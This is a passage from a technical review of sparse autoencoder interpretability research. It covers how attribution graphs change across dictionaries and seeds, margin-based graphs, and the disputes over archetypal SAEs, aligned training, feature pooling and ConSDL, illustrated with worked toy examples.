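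It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from more training. The paper states that all runs had the same number of optimisation steps and that they used each selected activation vector only once. But at the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million vectors fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the small runs made only one pass through their data, they had about a hundredth as many updates, and some of their features may not have had time to settle.

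The choice of training data also affects explanation scores. The paper compares random selection with farthest-point sampling, which favours activation vectors unlike those already selected. Farthest-point sampling gave higher explanation scores in 79% of the comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse. At 5 million vectors on Gemma, it selected vectors 29% longer than average, so the SAE learned from an unusual sample of the model's activations.

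## How does a change of dictionary alter an attribution graph?

A new dictionary changes an attribution graph in two ways. It changes the strengths of the edges, because each edge depends on the decoder vector of one feature and the encoder vector of another. It also changes the nodes, because different features are active. On TopK SAEs, the change in nodes seems to have the larger effect. When the features of one dictionary are rewritten as combinations of another's, they recover 85% of the graph between active features, but only 47% if the second graph contains only its own active features.

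### What an edge means

Take an SAE at one layer of a model (upstream) and another at the next layer (downstream). The model block between them turns the upstream activation vector into the downstream one. Suppose a researcher raises the coefficient of upstream feature i by a small amount δ.

- The upstream activation vector changes by δd_i, where d_i is the feature's decoder vector.
- The downstream activation vector changes by about δJd_i. J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs.
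- The encoder score of downstream feature j changes by about δ e_j · Jd_i, where e_j is that feature's encoder vector.

The edge from i to j is the change in score per unit of coefficient:

W_ji = e_j · Jd_i

Stacking the encoder vectors into a matrix E and the decoder vectors into a matrix D gives all the edges at once:

W = E J D

An edge of 0.5 means that raising the upstream coefficient by 0.1 raises the downstream score by about 0.05. J depends on the text, so each token position has its own graph. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, computes J at one position while holding the others fixed, so these edges leave out effects that pass through other tokens.

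### The same model with different edges

J belongs to the model, while E and D belong to the SAEs. Replacing either SAE therefore changes W even though the model stays the same. The toy dictionary from earlier shows how. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.6, 0.8) for "blue square". Let J have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and compare two possible encoder vectors for the downstream feature:

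| Upstream feature | Jd | Edge with encoder vector (0, 1) | Edge with encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| square | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| blue square | (0.6, 1.1) | 1.1 | 1.24 |

With the first encoder vector, "square" has twice the influence of "blue", whereas with the second, "blue" has more influence. Both graphs are correct, but they are about different downstream features. If the two features got similar written explanations, a researcher could easily mistake the difference between the graphs for a disagreement about the model.

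Changing the upstream dictionary has a milder effect in this example. Suppose the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the downstream encoder vector is (0.5, 1). One SAE might use "blue square" with a coefficient of 1, which gives a single edge of 1.1. Another might use "blue" at 0.6 and "square" at 0.8, which gives edges of 0.5 and 1.0. Multiplying each edge by its coefficient and adding the results gives 1.1 in both cases, so the graphs divide the same total influence between different features.

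This relationship holds more generally. If every decoder vector of SAE A is a combination of SAE B's decoder vectors, and the same is true of the encoder vectors, then

D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B

W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M

The matrices M and N contain the weights of the combinations. If the dictionaries differ only in the order of their features, M and N just reorder the edges. In real SAEs the combinations never fit exactly, and Li proves that the resulting error in the graph is the sum of one term from the decoder misfit and one from the encoder misfit. The derivation does not require the features to match one to one or the dictionaries to have the same width.

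However, it applies to the whole graph, including features that are inactive at the given position. Researchers normally read graphs that contain only the active features, so it matters how easily a feature becomes active or inactive.

### Two features swap places

A feature's margin measures this. For a TopK SAE, let a_(k) be the kth largest encoder score at a position and a_(k+1) the next largest. The margin of feature j is

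a_j − max(a_(k+1), 0) if the feature is active

a_j − max(a_(k), 0) if it is inactive

A feature's margin is its encoder score under ReLU, and its encoder score minus its threshold under JumpReLU. The margin is positive when the feature is active and negative when it is inactive.

The earlier example had the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.1, −0.2) and k = 2, so feature 2 has a margin of 0.05 and feature 3 a margin of −0.05. Suppose that removing an upstream feature changes the scores by (−0.02, −0.04, 0.03, 0, 0):

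| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Encoder score after | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Coefficient after | 0.88 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Prediction from the usual graph | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0 |

No score moved by more than 0.04, but two coefficients changed by about 0.5. The scores of features 2 and 3 each moved by less than their margins, which are calculated with all other scores held fixed. The two features still swapped because their scores moved by a combined 0.07, which is more than the gap between them.

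The usual graph misses the swap because it adds the predicted changes only to features that were already active. Li measures such mistakes by dividing the length of the error by the length of the true change in the coefficients, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. The usual graph scores 0.96 here, which is hardly better than predicting no change.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each encoder score and then applies TopK again. This gives the right answer in the example, and it is always exact if the block responds linearly to the intervention. With ReLU, the usual graph would also have been exact in the example, because features 2 and 3 would both have been active from the start.

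### How often this happens in real SAEs

Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs and one pair of public ReLU SAEs, all on small Pythia models, along with TopK SAEs trained for the study. At each of 512 positions, Li set each active upstream feature's coefficient to zero, one at a time, and recomputed the next layer exactly. "Share of change" is the fraction of the squared coefficient change from features that became active or inactive. The last two columns give the median error of each graph.

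| SAEs | Active set changed | Share of change | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia 70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 0.77 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia 70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| TopK, Pythia 70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 0.75 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| TopK, Pythia 160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 0.73 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| TopK, Pythia 70M deduplicated, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
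| TopK, Li's own, Pythia 70M, layers 3 and 4 | 92% | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU, Pythia 70M deduplicated, layers 3 and 4 | 69% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

In TopK SAEs, removing a single feature nearly always changes which features are active at the next layer, and these changes make up most of the effect. Features often cross zero in ReLU SAEs too, but their coefficients are close to zero when they do, so the crossings account for only 5% of the change. The public ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in training data and software, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the activation rule. The direction of the difference still follows from the mathematics, because TopK coefficients jump while ReLU coefficients change continuously.

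Smaller interventions cause fewer swaps. When Li weakened a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the active set changed in 19% to 25% of cases on the public TopK SAEs, and the usual graph had a median error of at most 0.02. The usual graph is therefore accurate for small changes, as expected of a derivative, but it is poor at predicting what would happen without a feature, which is what researchers tend to ask.

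Most of the margin graph's advantage comes from applying TopK again. In one control, Li predicted the score of every feature but compared it with the old cutoff. The median error on the first pair, averaged over interventions of different strengths, was 0.516, against 0.033 for the full method. A feature's margin is also not enough to predict whether it will become active. When Li ranked inactive features by margin alone, 43% of those predicted to become active did so. Ranking by predicted change alone gave 3%, and using both gave 85%.

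The margin graph becomes less accurate when a researcher removes many features at once. On the first pair, with all 16 active features removed, its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the usual graph. On a data-centre GPU, 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph and 2.9 milliseconds by running the block again, which gives the exact answer. The margin graph is therefore more useful for understanding why a graph goes wrong than for saving computation.

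One could also use margins to mark which parts of a graph are reliable. Li derives a limit on the error in a predicted score and accepts a prediction only if the feature's margin exceeds that limit. None of the 668 million accepted predictions was wrong. But after a full removal on the first pair, only 7% of the features predicted to be active passed this check, so most nodes in such a graph would have no guarantee.

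### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li found that, on subject-verb agreement, graphs that were better at predicting the coefficients were worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

The prompts had the form "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". The outcome was the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives the correct and the incorrect verb. Li removed or weakened a feature at layer 3 of Pythia 70M, wrote the predicted coefficients into layer 4 and compared the result with the true effect. Over 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect, the average errors were:

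| Coefficients written into layer 4 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Usual graph | 0.146 |
| Usual graph plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

In the fourth row, even the exact coefficients did worse than predicting no change, so the main problem is what the coefficients leave out, not the margin graph's remaining errors.

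An activation vector is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and a reconstruction residual, the part that the SAE fails to capture. When the activation vector changes, both parts change:

change in activation vector = change in reconstruction + change in residual

In the example above, the coefficients changed by (−0.02, −0.5, 0.48). If the three decoder vectors are perpendicular, the reconstruction changes by a vector of length 0.69. If the model's own activation vector changed by only 0.1, the residual must have changed by at least 0.59 in roughly the opposite direction, offsetting most of the change that the large swap in coefficients made to the reconstruction.

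The same happens in real TopK SAEs. The features that became active or inactive changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times the length of the whole change in the activation vector, compared with 0.045 times in the ReLU SAEs.

Li's test kept the residual from before the intervention, so the margin graph included the jumps but not the change in the residual that normally cancels them. The usual graph leaves out both, and the two omissions partly offset each other. In a check on separate prompts, the exact coefficients reproduced the true effect once Li added the new residual. The result is a reason not to treat coefficients as a complete description of the activation vector, but it doesn't make the usual graph a better account of which features change. It covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li dropped a planned second task, on repeated sequences, because the model solved too few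 of the prompts.

Graphs that span several layers have the same problem. Li predicted coefficients two layers downstream by first predicting and decoding the coefficients of the middle SAE. The error was 0.884 with the usual graph, 0.999 with the margin graph and 0.996 with the middle SAE's exact coefficients, so all three were nearly useless. Multiplying the Jacobians of the two blocks, without decoding from the middle SAE, gave an error of 0.053. A path through three SAEs can therefore mislead even if each of its features is well understood.

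Many swaps happen mainly in the SAE's description of the model, where a small change in the activation vector produces a large change in the list of active features. This matters for the stability of graphs because an SAE trained with another seed has different features near its cutoff, so it will probably swap different ones.

### Carrying a graph from one seed to another

Li also tested how much of a graph stays the same after retraining. Li trained six pairs of TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 32 on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M. These runs differed in both initial weights and data order. Another two runs shared their initial weights and differed only in data order.

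The experiment approximated each decoder and encoder vector of one SAE as a sum of up to 32 vectors from the other, with positive weights. It used these weights as M and N in the formula above to predict one SAE's graph from the other's. The score is the share of the original graph that the prediction recovers:

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared edges)

| What Li compared | Different seeds | Different data order only |
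|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, combinations | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Active features, combinations, all features of the second SAE | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active features, combinations, only active features of the second SAE | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Active features, one-to-one matching, only active features of the second SAE | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Matching features one-to-one between two dictionaries loses most of the attribution graph. Matching combinations of features recovers much more of it, so the two graphs have more in common than a list of matched features would suggest.

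Some of this recovery comes from the flexibility of the method. Li rotated the second dictionary at random, which destroys any real correspondence, and still got a score of 0.13. The score also depends on how many vectors each combination may use. On a separate sample, it was 0.25 with one vector, 0.40 with four and 0.57 with 32, where it was still rising. It is hard for a person to compare two graphs that match only after mixing 32 features.

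Only 20% of the upstream decoder vectors had a single close counterpart in the other SAE. Even with 32 vectors, 29% of the upstream decoder vectors and 76% of the downstream encoder vectors had no good approximation. Among the vectors that did fit, a decoder vector needed a median of five counterparts and an encoder vector two, so a typical edge between such features would correspond to about ten edges in the other graph.

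The largest loss comes from leaving out inactive features. In the toy case, the edge from "blue square" has a strength of 1.1, of which "blue" contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "square" contributes 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. If the second SAE scores "blue" just below its cutoff, "blue" disappears from the graph and the edge's predicted strength falls to 0.8, even though the model has not changed.

In the real SAEs, this kind of omission reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.47. To find where the loss came from, Li added inactive features back, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The closest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11%. However, a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, or 50 times the number of active ones, so "close to the cutoff" is a loose description. Recovering most of the lost graph this way would mean reading a very large graph.

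Even well-matched features are not always active together. When a downstream feature was active and had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9, the counterpart was active at the same position 84% of the time. If the same rate held independently for upstream features, both ends of an edge would be active in the second SAE about 71% of the time (0.84²). An edge can therefore be missing from the second graph even if both of its features have counterparts in the other dictionary.

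These SAEs were trained on 200 million activation vectors, which is fairly few. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, only about 20% of the upstream features in one SAE had a match under another seed, but this share was still rising, so longer training would probably make the graphs agree better. For the two runs with the same initial weights, the share of matches fell during training and ended at 30%, so the shared starting point still had an effect.

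For TopK SAEs, the experiment supports checking inactive features with scores near the cutoff before concluding that a connection is missing from a second graph. This applies even to unstable features, although they matter little for reconstruction on average.

### What about JumpReLU and gated SAEs?

Li measured selection changes only for TopK and ReLU, and transfer between seeds only for TopK. The paper defines the margin for JumpReLU but reports no JumpReLU measurements, and it does not test gated SAEs. The rest of this subsection is therefore inference.

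A JumpReLU coefficient jumps from zero to the threshold θ when its feature becomes active. In the swap example, a threshold of 0.47 for all features would have produced the same result as TopK, with feature 2 dropping from 0.5 to 0 and feature 3 rising from 0 to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.3, both features would have stayed active and neither coefficient would have jumped. The usual graph should therefore fail for JumpReLU in the same way, but how often it fails depends on how many scores lie near their thresholds.

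Whether a JumpReLU feature is active doesn't depend on other features' scores, so its margin is exactly how far its own score must move to turn it on or off. The same is true of BatchTopK SAEs after training. Gated SAEs with shared encoder directions are equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs once trained, so their coefficients should also jump when features turn on or off, except for features whose equivalent threshold is zero or negative.

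Edges may disappear abruptly even though ReLU coefficients change smoothly. An edge is a derivative, so a ReLU feature with a coefficient of 0.001 has edges just as strong as it would with a coefficient of 1. When the coefficient reaches zero, the feature and all its edges drop out of the graph. Multiplying each edge by its upstream coefficient would remove this jump for edges out of the feature but not for edges into it. A graph from a second ReLU SAE could therefore lose many edges of features with coefficients near zero, even though ReLU features on GPT-2 are more reproducible than TopK features. Repeating Li's transfer experiment with ReLU, JumpReLU and gated SAEs would show whether this happens and whether the most reproducible features give the most reproducible graphs.

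### Do coarser conclusions survive?

Researchers might hope that broader conclusions are more robust than individual edges, which change so easily. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make such a claim in *PHYSSAE* for physics-informed neural networks, small networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. They trained three ReLU SAEs on each of 18 networks, which covered six equations. Each SAE had 512 features for 128-dimensional activations.

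The dictionaries shared almost no features. Under one-to-one matching, the average cosine between matched features was 0.35, and only 1.5% of features had a cosine above 0.7. The best match among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.27, so this agreement is only a little better than chance.

Patil and colleagues then chose the features that correlated best with physical quantities such as the gradient of the solution. They removed each one from the network's activation vector and measured where the solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% for principal components. They conclude that this localisation is stable even though the features are not, and is therefore a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

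The experiment does not really test whether localisation survives a change of dictionary. The stability figure compares networks trained with different seeds, and the procedure chooses and removes features using only the first of each network's three SAEs. A proper test would repeat the removal with the second and third SAEs. The figure is also in doubt, because the paper reports a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. The table may include variation between physical quantities, which would explain part of the discrepancy.

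The paper also compares the chosen feature with similar features that were not chosen, using a measure defined to be negative when the chosen feature is more localised. The value is positive for four of the six equations, yet the paper interprets positive values as favourable. If almost any SAE feature has a localised effect, localisation may well survive retraining, but a researcher would learn little from it about the feature that happened to be chosen.

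*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gives better evidence of a conclusion that survives a change of dictionary. It studies recurrent language models, which store information from earlier tokens in a matrix and update it at every token. Each SAE feature is a small matrix that can stand in for one update. Young sorts the features into "registers", which resemble a single update the model makes, and "bundles", which do not. In the main SAE, trained on Qwen3.5-0.8B, 316 of 2,048 features were alive, including 222 registers and 94 bundles.

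After retraining with new seeds, fewer than 1% of the features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.9, but the number of features in each group varied by only 4% to 12%. If that first percentage includes dead features, it could not have exceeded about 15%. A statement such as "about two thirds of the live features are registers" would therefore still hold after retraining, but a claim about a particular feature, such as "feature 1335 is a register", would not.

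The two groups also appear under more than one activation rule:

| SAE | L0 | Registers | Bundles | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 32 | 222 | 94 | 1,732 |
| JumpReLU | about 1,142 | 1,259 | 773 | 16 |

Registers make up 70% of the live features under BatchTopK and 62% under JumpReLU. These shares agree reasonably well, but the JumpReLU SAE has about 36 times as many active features, so the two SAEs differ in sparsity as well as in activation rule.

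All three versions of the gated SAE that Young tried failed to train. With a hard gate, every feature became inactive early in training. A version with substitute gradients stalled at an average of 0.5 active features per input, and a version with a smooth gate had seven times the reconstruction error at the same L0. Since gated SAEs train well on ordinary activation vectors, the failures probably come from the training method in this setting. We don't yet know whether a working gated SAE would have the same two groups.

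It is also unclear how much the division into groups matters. Young replaced the model's own update with a feature and checked whether this disturbed the output less than deleting the update. It did so about 91% of the time for registers and 89% for bundles, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups describe the dictionary reproducibly, but a feature's group does not predict how well the feature, at its natural strength, can replace an update.

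Another way to make a graph coarser is to merge related features into groups, often called supernodes. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* does this automatically by comparing the contexts in which features are active. It proves that the distance between two features changes only slightly if those contexts change slightly. It also proves that a feature keeps its best match if the gap to the second-best match is more than twice the error in the estimated distances. This is also a margin condition, and features whose two best matches are nearly tied will fail it. The theorems make supernodes a promising unit for comparing graphs across seeds, but whether retrained SAEs meet the conditions has to be tested.

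### Changes that come from the prompts

A graph can also vary while the dictionary stays the same, if it depends on a sample of prompts. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build graphs of this kind to steer a model away from behaviours such as toxic language. Their edges do not use a Jacobian. They connect features in successive SAEs if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity. They then keep the edges that are more common on prompts with the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts:

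score of an edge = frequency on target prompts − frequency on contrasting prompts

The steering method averages the decoder vectors of all features at a layer that have at least one remaining edge, then adds the average to the activation vector.

New prompts can change which edges pass the threshold, even when the model and both SAEs stay the same. Suppose an edge appears on 40% of target prompts and 20% of contrasting prompts, so its true score is 0.2. With 100 prompts of each kind, the estimated score has a standard error of about 0.06. If the threshold is 0.15, the edge would fall below it in about one sample in five.

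The steering vector should vary much less than the edges, because it is an average of decoder vectors. If new prompts replaced 4 of the 20 features at a layer, and features at the next layer changed independently at the same rate, only about 64% of the edges would keep both ends (0.8²). But if all the decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.2 with one another, the old and new steering vectors would have a cosine of 0.97. The intervention could then work almost equally well even though the graph had changed noticeably.

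Variation from the choice of prompts is a separate problem from seed dependence, and more prompts would reduce it without any retraining. Saadatinia and colleagues use fixed public SAEs, so resampling their prompts doesn't show how the graph would change with a new dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B they use Gemma Scope, whose shared seed may make some decoder vectors at different layers similar, and a rule based on decoder cosine could add an edge because of that similarity. Retraining the SAEs from separate seeds might remove such an edge, but adding prompts would not.

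## Can training make dictionaries more stable?

Some training methods make SAEs agree more across seeds, but two runs can agree for different reasons. The activations may lead both runs to the same features from different starting points, or the method may give both runs the same starting point, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about the model. The dispute over archetypal SAEs is about this difference.

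### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere in the activation space. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If the data were (2, 0) and (0, 1), a decoder vector could be (1, 0.5) but not (−1, 1). This constraint is meant to make SAEs trained from different random seeds learn more similar dictionaries, since they can no longer use directions unrelated to the data.

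Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarised the data with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and averaged over 32,000 cluster centres. The centres miss the outermost data points, so a relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a short distance away from its average:

D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is a decoder vector, C contains the cluster centres, W contains the averaging weights, and each row of Λ is a correction with length at most δ. Training adjusts W and Λ while C stays fixed. The method works with any activation rule, and Fel and colleagues used TopK.

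For their main comparison, they trained SAEs with 2,000 features on DINOv2, an image model. The last column shows the average cosine similarity under one-to-one matching, from four runs with different seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Agreement across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU | 0.899 | 0.539 |
| Relaxed archetypal, with TopK | 0.893 | 0.927 |

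The archetypal constraint seems to raise agreement enormously at almost no cost. (ReLU is also more reproducible than TopK here, as on GPT-2, but JumpReLU is not.)

Fel and colleagues also tested the quality of the features. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately the best single feature for each object predicted whether it was present. Across four image models, relaxed archetypal SAEs scored 94% to 96% and TopK SAEs scored 81% to 83%. The TopK scores are poor, because a feature that never activates would score 56% to 80%, depending on the size of the set.

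### Did the runs ever differ?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from a shared starting dictionary. The published code starts W as an identity matrix and Λ at zero, so each decoder vector starts as the corresponding cluster centre. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs begin with the same dictionary and differ only in their encoders and the order of the data. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not share a starting dictionary.

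Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (movement towards agreement from different starting points). To measure stabilisation, they trained pairs of TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia 160M and tracked the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each decoder vector to the nearest one in the other SAE. Archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed at zero distance throughout training. When they had separate random starts, their distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this test.

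They then initialised an ordinary TopK SAE with the same cluster centres, to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. The distances in this table use one-to-one matching, and lower is better.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
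| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start agrees better and reconstructs better than the archetypal one, so the archetypal constraint isn't needed for stability, at least in these two settings. On Pythia, the constraint also greatly reduces explained variance. Other groups have had similar trouble with archetypal SAEs outside the original experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text activations, and *Beyond SAEs* left them out of its comparison because none of the settings tried gave stable results.

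The second criticism is that the metric uses cosines, which measure angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large average component look alike even when they differ in everything else. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but after subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 on Pythia and 0.298 on DINOv2, but fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

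The metric is probably a smaller problem than the identical starting dictionaries. Unrelated centres have an average cosine of 0.3, far below the score of 0.927, but starting from the same dictionary could easily produce a score that high.

The criticism rests only on rabbit images for DINOv2 and one layer of Pythia, with no search over settings. The random-start test may also have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If the random weights in W were spread over thousands of centred cluster centres, the averages would nearly cancel, leaving a starting dictionary made mostly of the random corrections in Λ. Slow convergence from there would not be entirely due to the constraint.

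A fair test would give each run its own clustering, with a different seed and data sample, and would let ordinary TopK SAEs start from cluster centres too. It would subtract the mean before computing cosines, compare SAEs at equal reconstruction, and report the distance throughout training. The collage test needs the same control, because the cluster centres alone might explain why archetypal features match objects so well. It is unclear whether Fel and colleagues have responded publicly. The most useful response would be to run a version of this test on their original image models.

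### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also have a competing method, so they are not neutral in this dispute. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's encoder vector e_i and decoder vector d_i can point in unrelated directions. *Aligned Training*, the paper that presents their method, requires the inner product of these two vectors to equal 1 for every feature.

The natural value of the inner product e_i · d_i is 1. If the activation vector is c · d_i and we ignore the biases, the correct coefficient is c and the encoder score is c (e_i · d_i), so the two are equal only if the inner product is 1. In ordinary SAEs, Brzozowski and Chung found that the inner products fall into two groups, one of well-aligned features and one of features with values near zero. Features with higher values were also more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and tended to have better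 explanations (correlation 0.32).

The method trains a free vector v_i and computes the encoder vector from it:

e_i = v_i + α_i d_i

α_i = (1 − v_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²

If d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and v_i = (1, 0), then v_i · d_i = 0.6, so α_i = 0.4 and e_i = (1.24, 0.32). This gives e_i · d_i = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. The cosine between e_i and d_i is only 0.78, so the method constrains their directions without making the vectors equal. Weight tying, an older technique that forces them to be equal, also reduced dead features in Brzozowski and Chung's experiments but made reconstruction worse.

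Aligned training improved reconstruction for ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B at every width and sparsity penalty tested. It also reduced dead features to nearly zero, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma, it also reduced dead features but improved reconstruction over only part of the sparsity range.

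Brzozowski and Chung tested stability using SAEs of the same width on Gemma. For both ReLU and TopK, aligned SAEs agreed more across seeds than standard ones did. With TopK (k = 20), the gap appeared early in training and then widened. They plot these results without stating values, so it is hard to say how much stability improved. The runs started from different dictionaries, so this is stabilisation as Brzozowski and Chung define it.

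Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead features. If 20% of a dictionary is dead and matches at a chance level of 0.15, while the live features match at 0.8, the average is 0.67. Reviving the dead features could raise the average to 0.8 without making the other features more reproducible.

Brzozowski and Chung instead attribute the gain to the constraint removing a rotational freedom that lets different seeds produce different dictionaries. This is doubtful as a general explanation. The two toy dictionaries, one with vectors at 0 and 90 degrees and the other at −15 and 105, represent "blue" and "square" equally well. Both satisfy the constraint exactly when their encoders recover the right coefficients, so the constraint cannot distinguish between them. It also removes only one of the 2,304 dimensions in which each encoder vector on Gemma can vary. The constraint may still help by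 making training smoother, which would fit the early gap, but a comparison restricted to live features would be more informative.

### Pooling features from several seeds

Instead of changing how one SAE trains, Gerasimov and colleagues train several and keep the features that recur. Their procedure for GPT-2 has four steps:

1. Train TopK SAEs with different seeds and go through all their features in order.
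2. Keep a feature only if its cosine with every feature already kept is below 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each remaining feature reappears among the source SAEs, and select the 16,384 most reproducible.
4. Start a new SAE from the selected features and tune it on about 2 million tokens.

After tuning, Gerasimov and colleagues' new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard TopK SAE, which had an explained variance of 0.892 in their main comparison. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. The share of unstable features fell as the team added source SAEs, and a modest number of sources was enough for stable features to dominate.

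Scores on SAEBench changed little. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and the sparse probing score from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090, on two tests of whether removing features erases one concept without damaging others.

An ordinary TopK SAE probably already contains most of the stable features, since nearly every run finds them, but they make up only about half of its dictionary. Pooling can therefore remove unstable features more easily than it can add stable ones. The rest of the new dictionary has to come from features that recur in only some runs. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, the selected features had reappearance probabilities of about 0.3 or more before tuning.

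Tuning then made some features less reproducible. This fits with the fact that unstable features contribute slightly to reconstruction, and it suggests that longer tuning could undo part of the gain.

Gerasimov and colleagues say that pooling avoids the usual trade-off between stability and explained variance, but they claim this only for SAEs built from several runs, not for any single training objective. The 2 million tokens of tuning are also only a small part of the total training, since each source SAE is first trained on a billion tokens. A further test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of seeds and compare them. The pooled features reappear among the source SAEs, but two pools could still select different features from the large middle group.

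They also tried changing the reconstruction loss. Squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary little, so training may leave features there poorly determined. Replacing the squared error ‖r‖² with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

increases the weight of those directions. Here r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and α runs from 0 (ordinary squared error) to 1. Raising α reduced the unstable fraction but made explained variance much worse.

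### Replacing the one-pass encoder

An ordinary encoder computes all its scores in one step, so each feature's score doesn't account for what the other features explain. In the toy dictionary, "blue" is (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1) and "blue square" is (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, the activation vector (1, 0), which is pure blue, produces scores of 1, 0 and 0.6. "Blue square" gets a positive score because it overlaps with "blue". A threshold above 0.6 would set that feature to zero here, but it would also do so for a real blue square of strength 0.6.

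Optimising the coefficients for each input avoids this problem. The aim is to find nonnegative coefficients z that minimise

½‖h − b_dec − Dz‖² + λ Σ z_i

In the toy case, take b_dec = 0, λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.5. Each step moves the coefficients so as to reduce the current error, subtracts 0.05 and sets negative values to zero:

| Step | blue | square | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
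| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

As "blue" explains more of the input, less remains for "blue square" to explain, and the coefficient of "blue square" falls to zero. Shrinkage makes the limit 0.9 instead of 1.

The wrong coefficients also affect the dictionary, because training would keep updating the decoder vector for "blue square" on inputs that contain no square. *Beyond SAEs* hypothesizes that such updates make dictionaries depend on the seed.

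Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), drops the encoder. For each batch, it finds the coefficients with 30 steps of a faster version of the procedure above, then refits the nonzero ones without the penalty. In the toy case, this refit would raise 0.9 to 1. It then updates the decoder while holding the coefficients fixed. An extra loss term pushes apart very similar features that are active on the same input.

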